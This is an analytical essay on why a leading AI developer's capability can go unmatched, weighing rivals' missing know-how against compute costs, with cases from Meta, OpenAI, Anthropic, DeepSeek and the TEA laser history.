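# When one AI developer is ahead: what an unmatched capability says about its rivals

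## What it means to reproduce a capability, and the claim at issue

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Occasionally one of these companies shows a capability that no other developer has shown. A capability here means a kind of task that an AI system does at a stated level on a stated test, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal standard. Some observers conclude from such a lead that the rivals are clueless, since otherwise they would have done the same. Others conclude that the capability must be very hard to build.

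GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, prompted an example of this reasoning. By the end of that year no other company had a better model. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "clearly have some substantial tricks that they haven't shared yet". Earlier in the essay he had described language models as "quite easy to build" for anyone with the right data and the money for chips, which made a secret the natural explanation for the delay. A year later, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (2024), Willison counted 18 organisations with models above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The earliest of these models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, within two months of his remark about tricks, so Google had presumably done most of the work by the time he made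 it. OpenAI may still have had tricks that its rivals worked out for themselves or learned from people who changed jobs.

Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, had argued the opposite case that spring. He circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in May, in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. "We have no secret sauce," Sernau wrote. His evidence was how quickly hobbyists and academics had improved LLaMA, a Meta model whose trained parameters had leaked in early March. He said they were doing things with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He also thought secrecy was nearly pointless, because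 Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

Patel and Ahmad warned that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Its forecast that open models would eclipse closed ones has been only moderately accurate. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. That was more than three years after Sernau wrote that the gap was closing "astonishingly quickly". The same dispute arose again in 2026 over the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute considered those skills part of a broader trend once an OpenAI model performed on a par with Mythos.

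### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict them, while the training software adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (its weights, or parameters) whenever a prediction is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Engineers measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report.

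Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. Developers may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers automatically, so the model can practise at great length. Post-training generally needs less compute than pretraining but more human labour. It has also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. Finally, developers add software that lets the model browse, run programs or plan over many steps, which can also raise its test scores. A lead can therefore start at any stage, and outsiders can't easily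 tell whether it came from, say, a bigger pretraining run or a cleverer reward scheme.

The training run that produces a released model accounts for only part of what its developer spends on compute. Before that run, developers also spend on testing what works, generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the split between final runs and this other work at three companies. They used disclosures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, made when they went public, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

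| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation may differ, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Still, when people compare models, it matters whether they count only the final training run or all of development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

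### What developers publish and what they withhold

Outsiders see little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, including the size of the training data and the cost of the model. The average was just over 40 points, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may be because the researchers rewrote the items and added companies. But some developers also stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the training compute of its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

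Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about, yet an outsider trying to explain a lead would most want those facts. Companies that release their weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered their main models for download but averaged only 30 points, and Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI noted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Companies do tend to publish test results, so the public usually has the score and has to guess at the inputs.

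### Matching a capability and reproducing it

A rival matches a capability when its system reaches the same measured level by any route. It reproduces the capability when it reaches that level through its own training work, without training on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a developer with little compute might keep up. The developer can invent better methods than the leader's, or rebuild the leader's innovations from publications, gossip or the knowledge of people it hires. It can also train on a large number of answers generated by the leader's model, which people in the field loosely call distillation. All three routes can lead to a match, but only the first two can lead to a reproduction.

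A reproduction is good evidence that the rival knew how to build the capability and could afford to. If the rival matched it through distillation, that shows the rival could learn from a finished example, which might not have existed without the leader.

Sernau's memo blurs this distinction. It lists Vicuna, a chatbot that a team from several universities built in March 2023 for $300, as having reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard. The team started from Meta's leaked LLaMA and trained it on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had posted online. Meta had already paid for the pretraining, and ChatGPT supplied the examples of how a good assistant answers, so the $300 covered only the last step. Even the parity is uncertain, because another OpenAI model did the grading and Sernau himself called the method suspect. The memo's timeline also lists models that the chipmaker Cerebras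 trained from scratch using GPT-3's architecture. That was a real attempt at reproduction, but GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then.

The distinction is not always sharp, because the web now holds a great deal of AI-generated text and a developer can train on a leader's outputs unintentionally. Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of distillation, because ordinary web text could have the same effect. Developers guard their training data closely, so outsiders often can't tell which kind of catching up has taken place.

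### What would close the gap

To distinguish "they don't know how" from "it is very hard", suppose someone gave the rival the leader's recipe, meaning the full set of choices behind the model: its data, architecture, settings and order of training stages. Suppose the rival also gained the practical skill that experienced people have but that is never written down. If the rival could then build the capability with the resources it already has, it lacked know-how. If it would still need much more compute, data or time, the capability is hard to reproduce, at least for that rival.

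A rival that fails even when given the leader's recipe may or may not have already known it. To find out, one has to ask whether the rival would succeed with the leader's chips, data and schedule but without the recipe. If it would still fail, it lacks know-how too. The resources in this test should be enough to build the model but not to search at length for methods, because a developer with enough compute and years can gain know-how through experiments.

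The two answers combine in four ways. The examples are invented.

| Lacks know-how? | Hard to reproduce? | Example | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The leader's model reads damaged handwriting because its team discovered a better order for two training stages. The rival has the same scans and as many chips. | The recipe |
| No | Yes | The leader's model summarises entire court archives after a training run fifty times larger than the rival can afford, on methods that everyone has read about. | Compute |
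| Yes | Yes | The leader's model plans month-long building projects. It needed an unpublished way of scoring practice attempts and a training run beyond the rival's means. | The recipe and the compute together |
| No | No | The leader's model sets crosswords in Welsh. The rival has the method and the chips, and nobody there has asked for crosswords. | A decision to do it |

In the building-project example, both conclusions are true because the rival lacks both the recipe and the chips. With only the recipe, it would know which training run to launch but not have enough compute for it, and if it got the chips without the recipe, it would use them on the wrong training. So evidence that a capability took an enormous amount of compute doesn't show that rivals know how to build it, and proof that the leader has a secret method doesn't show that the capability takes little compute.

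How hard a capability is to reproduce also depends on who is trying. OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 cost about $500 million, on Denain and Wu's figures, more than three times what MiniMax spent on all R&D compute in a year. Some rivals could not afford that, while others easily could. The leader's total spending is the wrong measure because much of it went on finding out what works, and a rival with the recipe could skip that search. This test therefore treats the cost of the search as part of the cost of know-how. But some of the spending outside the final runs paid for artificial training data, which a rival might have to generate again.

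### Other reasons why no rival has matched a capability

The Welsh crosswords are one of many cases where a rival has both the recipe and the means to reproduce a capability but hasn't done so. Often it hasn't had time. Even a developer that understood a closed model's innovations on the day of release would still have to start a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates takes perhaps three months. One would therefore expect no matches in the first weeks after a release, whether rivals understood the innovations fully or not at all.

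A rival may also not have tried to match the capability. Developers ration their chips and staff, and they drop things they know how to do. In April 2026, R&D World cited the end of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, among the signs that companies were steering scarce capacity towards their most valuable business customers. A later list of companies offering a video generator would have had to leave out OpenAI, even though it knew how to build one.

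A rival may also have the capability but not have released it. In 2025, OpenAI reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems with an unreleased experimental model, which the public knew about because OpenAI announced the result. Companies do not always announce such results, and they can benefit from waiting. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said in September 2026 that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as adding that Astra had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. While Astra was unreleased, a comparison of released products would have put OpenAI further back than it was.

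Finally, the lead may be partly an artefact of the test. A model's score is inflated if its training data contained the test questions, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much the two overlap. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, and that it is a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set of benchmarks. A real lead disappears on a test that has become too easy, because everyone scores near the top, and a rival that is close behind can seem to lack the capability entirely if the test is still too hard for nearly everyone.

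## The view that rivals lack the know-how

The know-how a rival lacks may be many small decisions rather than one secret. The "tricks" that Willison suspected at OpenAI in 2023 could have been several dozen choices about data and settings, each uninteresting on its own, that together determine whether a training run works. On this view, a rival can read every paper the leader publishes, buy the same chips and still fail.

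### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is an unusually well-documented example from physics. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this gas laser in January 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half an atmosphere. At high pressure, electricity tends to jump through a gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians avoided this by sending very short pulses across the laser rather than along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler of the two versions could build another in a few days.

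For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser by the summer of 1971. Several groups had tried to make one work from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but he found none that had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up. Another laboratory bought a laser from a manufacturer after its own attempt failed.

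The builders withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist said he had always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". The builders left out other things because they didn't know them. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the lasers worked.

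The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge for skill of this kind, which people have but cannot fully put into words. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or a culture rather than following formulae. Written instructions can also mislead. For one version of the laser, the originators supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

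A commenter on an AI forum has made a similar argument about machine learning. The commenter wrote that many of the field's papers describe simple ideas that are very tricky to get working, so much of a developer's "secret sauce" may be the dozen or so people who know the right settings for a public algorithm. Engineers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts; one, for example, controls how strongly each wrong prediction changes the model's weights. The commenter couldn't recall any laboratory whose lead had rested on an entire secret algorithm. This is one person's impression, but it makes the know-how view easier to believe, because a rival could know everything in the textbooks and still lack a hundred such settings.

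The comparison with lasers has limits, because engineers train a model by running software that records most settings exactly. Someone who got hold of the leader's code and data could probably repeat the training with much less help than the laser builders needed. But code contains less of the judgement that engineers use when a run goes wrong, or when they have to guess which result from a small experiment will still hold in a run a thousand times larger. Rivals need that judgement because they have different data and often different chips, so they rarely copy a model exactly and have to build something new.

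### Secrecy and pay as evidence

Developers act as if their rivals would benefit from learning what they know. When OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend eleven weeks with its staff and internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors.

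METR named the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw a wider range of internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own description, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute Anthropic used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor could use such figures to see how the leader divided its compute and what had slowed it down, and so avoid many experiments and some expensive dead ends.

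Still, the redactions are weak evidence that rivals lack the know-how. Anthropic would gain little by publishing the figures and might lose something, so it had reason to withhold them even if its rivals already knew most of them. Its stated worry was that other developers would go faster, which doesn't imply that they would otherwise be stuck. The figures may also be hard to use. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

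One published finding gives the know-how view more support. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so something else must have changed. But METR guesses that most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, came from AI helping with the research. To get the same help, a rival that had read Anthropic's notes would still need models as useful as the ones Anthropic's researchers use.

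Pay is a more direct measure of what knowledge is worth. A company that hires a rival's researcher can't lawfully take the rival's code or data, so it is paying for what the person knows and can do. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that offers on that scale were for a small number of leadership roles. Still, one such offer would equal about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. Meta was presumably paying for these people's future ideas as well as what they had learned at OpenAI, and it isn't clear from the offers how much it valued each.

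### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta made those offers because it had money and chips and was behind. It had released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. An experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, came second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The version that people could download later ranked around thirty-second, below models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released the year before. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model of the family.

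A shortage of money can't explain this, because Meta could clearly have afforded a training programme of OpenAI's size. Meta reported capital spending of about $39 billion for 2024 and $72 billion for 2025, while OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because Meta's spending also paid for the data centres behind its social networks and advertising.

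In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) called their release an important test of the company's AI investments.

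Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on agentic tasks, meaning work that a model carries out over many steps. An independent comparison was nearly as favourable. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the models these scores on its Intelligence Index at the time of the launch:

| Model | Developer | Score |
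|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |

About sixteen months after the hiring drive began, Meta was within two points of the highest score in that comparison. Such an index combines many tests, so a developer can match the leaders overall while still lacking a particular skill. It is also unclear from the score whether Meta reproduced the leaders' capabilities or matched them in some other way.

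The simplest reading is that Meta lacked know-how and hired people who had it. Its budget was already enormous before Llama 4, but its results recovered only after it recruited people who had worked on the leaders' models. When it released Muse Spark, Meta also said it had rebuilt its pretraining methods and now needed far less compute to match Llama 4 Maverick. If so, better methods were available that Meta had not been using. But this is Meta's account of its own progress, and it doesn't separate what the recruits already knew from what they worked out after they arrived.

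A second explanation is how a company is organised. It may employ people who know what to do but let others make the decisions, or make several teams compete for the same chips. Meta replaced its leadership and its researchers at nearly the same time, so nobody can say how the old researchers would have done under the new leadership. The two explanations also overlap, because when know-how exists mainly in people's practice, a badly run company can lose it as they leave. Two of the researchers behind Meta's original LLaMA, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in 2023 to found the French company Mistral.

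Meta may have had different goals for Llama, which would explain only some of the gap on tests of the hardest tasks. It gave Llama away, and both of the Llama 4 models it released used only 17 billion of their parameters for each word they processed, which made them cheap to run. The Muse Wonder models, by contrast, are proprietary, and Meta charges for them. But Meta was trying to compete, and fell short, with Behemoth, which it had presented as better than several of the leaders' models at science and mathematics.

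Data may have mattered too, and Meta's purchase of half of a data company suggests that it thought so. Outsiders have long had trouble telling whether a model is better because of its data or its methods. When DeepMind published its language model Gopher in 2021, a forum commenter noted that it had drawn on about 2.1 terabytes of books, while two comparable models had used a public collection with about 0.1 terabytes. The commenter thought this could explain Gopher's advantage, but that unpublished methods or better settings could explain it equally well. A developer might know exactly which data it needed but be unable to obtain it, and then hiring a rival's engineers would not help much.

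Meta's experience is good evidence that a developer can have ample compute and still trail its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a lack of know-how was the cause, because Meta changed its staff, management, data supply and commercial aims within about a year.

### When rivals don't believe it will work

Another version of this view is that rivals do not believe the method will work. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked why nobody else had built it. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent when developers make them larger and train them on more varied data. Gwern argued that Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the means ("they have the hardware, they have the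 budgets, they have the people") but did not believe that scaling would work.

Gwern had a good case. Training GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Gwern's essay puts the cost at around $5 million, which was trivial for Google. GPT-3's architecture dated from early 2018, and OpenAI had described the model in a paper. Yet by late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 was announced, no other developer had published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters.

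Gwern attributed the delay to each laboratory's priorities. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by finding the right algorithms, roughly one for each ability of the brain, and saw compute as a tool for that search. Google Brain preferred work it could soon use in products. OpenAI could not hope to beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had less to lose by betting on size. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said much the same about earlier progress in neural networks. He said that the ideas already existed and that, besides data and compute, the field had needed conviction.

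DeepMind's Gopher complicates this account. DeepMind announced the 280-billion-parameter model in December 2021 but had trained it about a year earlier, so it was probably already preparing a rival to GPT-3 when Gwern counted none in October 2020. Gwern asked in the essay whether something similar was "brewing away inside DeepMind", but judged that DeepMind lacked the vision for it. Gwern may well have been right about what DeepMind's researchers had believed before GPT-3, but the absence of a published rival was poor evidence of what they believed five months after its release.

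A lack of conviction can count as a lack of know-how, because know-how includes knowing what to do. Before May 2020, nobody had shown that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2 would be worth its cost. A developer that doubted it was missing something important, even if it understood every technique involved. Similarly, Collins reports that the inventors of the TEA laser built their first device despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work.

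Once the GPT-3 paper was out, any developer could read what OpenAI had done and how well the result performed. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) recalls a consensus that the paper was disappointing. A developer that took this view had the essential recipe and the money but chose to spend the money on something else. This was a mistake of judgement more than a lack of know-how. Gwern also cautioned about the amount of "tweaking and special sauce" that such a model requires, so even a convinced rival would have had some know-how to acquire.

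A successful demonstration also quickly removes this kind of ignorance. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Gwern quotes, thought that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is, in his words, "already some 50% of his way" to it. An AI developer that announces a new capability gives the same help to every competitor at once. Disbelief can explain why the leader got there first, but the longer the capability is public, the less well disbelief explains why rivals still haven't matched it.

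### How long ignorance lasts

The obvious objection to the know-how view is that people change jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Sernau argued in a 2023 memo that secrecy at Google was nearly pointless for this reason. If a dozen people know the settings that matter, a rival can hire some of them, so it should not lack the know-how for long.

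How long rivals lack the know-how depends a good deal on whether someone who has it joins them. Within eighteen months of the first news of the TEA laser, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins mapped twelve transfers of knowledge between laboratories, and in four of them a person had moved for a long period. The others relied on visits and telephone calls, often repeated after a first attempt had failed. A later book on the same laboratories adds that nobody succeeded with advice from a middleman. This suggests that gossip about a rival's AI model helps a developer much less than hiring one of the engineers who trained it.

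Knowledge can spread far more slowly when few people have it and they seldom travel. Physicists in Moscow measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement. Collins (2001) attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. AI developers are much better connected than Soviet and Western laboratories were, so this case is extreme and a poor guide to how quickly know-how spreads among them.

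The closest evidence from AI suggests that acquiring missing know-how takes months rather than decades. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took less than a year to set up its infrastructure for training large models, according to a contributor to a forum discussion. Its founders had years of practice but no code from OpenAI. Meta took about ten months from the start of its hiring drive to Muse Spark, and another six to Muse Wonder. Some of that time went on ordinary building and training, so a lack of know-how can explain only part of it.

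Several things slow the spread of knowledge even where staff move freely. A frontier model is the work of a large group. In the same forum discussion, one participant guessed that a typical large-model paper came from two to five partly specialised subteams, so a single recruit would bring only part of the method. Recruits must also adapt what they know to a different company's software and chips. Meta's decision to hire many people at once makes sense if it expected these problems.

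A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who leaves the leader in January knows its methods as of January, and the leader keeps improving them. METR estimates that in the year after October 2025, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace. If that is right, a rival that learns Anthropic's methods six months late is as far behind as one that learned them a year late used to be. A leader can therefore stay ahead even if every secret leaks, as long as it produces new ones quickly enough. At any given time, its rivals would then know how to build the models it released a year or so earlier, but would not know its latest methods.

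Rivals can also work things out for themselves. The Canadian military kept the TEA laser secret for two years, but a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind with the more advanced version. Neither seems to have thought of the simpler version. Collins estimates that one British laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by asking another about the electrodes.

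Lack of know-how is a reasonable explanation for a lead of a few months, and sometimes for one of a year or more. It is much less convincing when a capability has been public for several years and competitors have hired the people who built it. If those competitors have tried throughout and still can't match it, they more likely lack something new employees can't bring with them, such as compute or data.

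## The view that the capability is costly to reproduce

A rival that hires the leading developer's engineers doesn't get its chips. If a capability needs ten times as much compute as the rival can buy, the rival may understand every step and still be unable to build it. Or it may be able to buy the compute, but only after a year or two of raising money and waiting for data centres. In either case the rival knows roughly what to do but is held back by cost or time.

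### The gap in compute

Anson Ho made this case in April 2026, in the Epoch AI essay on how developers with little compute might keep up. He started from a comparison of budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The figures that Epoch AI collected cover different periods:

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic (all of 2025) | MiniMax (first nine months) | Z.ai (first half) |
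|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |

At the same rate, the two Chinese companies would together have spent about $620 million over a full year, and Anthropic spent 11 times that. The ratio is only about seven for R&D compute alone, because part of the overall gap comes from Anthropic having many more customers. The Anthropic figures are rough because they come from press reports of the company's own projections. But the gap is large however the figures are read, and there is little sign that it has closed. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, while China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

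A developer with less compute can try to use it more efficiently. Ho's main point is that this closes the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps a rival with more compute. If a new method halves the compute that both need, a rival with ten times as much compute still has a tenfold advantage.

Poorer developers do have some advantages in finding new methods. Scarcity makes them economical, and they can try unusual designs because a failed run costs them less. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, invented several methods that other companies now use. But an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and the larger tests are expensive. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Richer companies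 also pay better. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. He notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's most important innovations, including reasoning models, though he concedes that some may not have needed much compute to invent.

Copying helps both sides too. The leaders read the papers that open developers publish and hire their researchers. Copying also doesn't seem to spare followers the cost of experiments, though data from three companies can't settle the matter. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs, because they could learn from the leaders which ideas to skip. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's could be as low as Z.ai's without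 its video generator.

That leaves training on a leader's outputs, which Ho thinks could narrow the gap severalfold but probably not tenfold. He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, unless they make a breakthrough as large as reasoning models were.

His argument explains well why such developers stay behind, but cost may not be the only reason. A company that can't afford many experiments will also know less, and Denain and Wu say that a competitor that had learned the leader's methods could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The tenfold gap may therefore hold rivals back largely by limiting what they learn.

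Compute explains less among the richest developers. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That puts OpenAI at more than twice Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored above GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis's October 2026 comparison. Anthropic's spending has grown faster since 2025, which may partly explain the result. Ho himself thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

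### Methods that pay off more at scale

Ho also relies on the idea that some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing small language models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's models, with ones built on an older architecture called the LSTM. More training compute reduces a model's error in predicting text. Some error always remains, but the rest falls roughly as a power of compute, and it fell faster for the Transformer.

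Suppose this removable error is aC^(−α) for the older architecture and bC^(−β) for the newer one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. Let f(C) be the saving, so that the newer model needs only C/f(C) to match an older model trained with C. Setting the two errors equal gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The exponent on C is positive because β is larger than α, so the saving grows with compute. If α and β were equal, the saving would be the same for small and large developers.

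Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the saving in these experiments as 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Those values imply that each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving about 2.6 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 along the general trend in compute for notable models, which is well below the compute of the largest training runs. They could account for a total saving of 3,360 times relative to the LSTM. Most of it came from the move to Transformers (352 times) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data (3.7 times). The many smaller improvements they tested, such as changes to how a network normalises its internal signals, helped by about the same factor at every size.

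The estimate is a long extrapolation: it is for runs of around 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped at about 10^18, and at less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. Even if the estimate is right, the switch to Transformers can't explain why one developer leads today, because every serious developer now uses them. The finding supports Ho's argument about the present only if the leaders' newer, unpublished methods also give larger gains at larger scale. If those methods resemble the many small improvements, a poorer developer that learned them would gain by the same factor as the leader.

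### What DeepSeek shows about cost

The usual objection is that DeepSeek's R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests within months, apparently with about a tenth of the training compute. The compute comparison is shaky because Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. It also leaves out the experiments that came before the training of the finished models. DeepSeek could see from o1 that such a model was possible, and OpenAI, which had far more chips, was free to use whatever DeepSeek published.

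These replies defend Ho's claim that poorer developers will struggle to keep up in every area, year after year. They are less helpful for explaining why a single capability is unmatched. A rival needs to match that capability only once, and DeepSeek's result suggests that a tenth of the training compute can sometimes be enough. To argue that a particular capability is too expensive for rivals, one needs an estimate of what that capability cost, rather than the leader's total budget.

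### The argument from Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, once seemed to show that the leading developers had few secrets. Meta published a detailed report on how it had built the model. Training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two and a half months on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta had chosen a conservative design and used well-known methods.

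A participant in a forum discussion argued that the leading developers had no methods that multiplied the value of their compute many times over. If they had, their models would have been far better than Meta's Llama 3.1, which came close to the best models of its day. Meta's report described only competent use of about as much compute as the leaders had. Another participant, who expected more from new algorithms, agreed that the leaders didn't seem to have more than a twofold advantage over published methods.

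Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said something similar about Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. He estimated that it was trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, while many Western frontier models used between 10^25 and 10^26. In his view, "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters", and the same team might have competed with the leaders if it had had as many chips as they did.

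The Llama case is unusually good evidence because it is close to a real test of know-how. Meta had resources like the leaders' but not their recipes, and it nearly matched them. One weakness is that benchmarks can understate or overstate the gap between models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argued that one family of models may seem better than another merely because its developer trained it on more material related to the test. They proposed training all the models on the same test-related material before comparing them.

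The larger problem is that comparing released models cannot reveal what a developer has yet to release. Less than two months after Meta released Llama 3.1, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI must have been working on this important advance in secret while Llama 3.1 looked nearly level with its released models.

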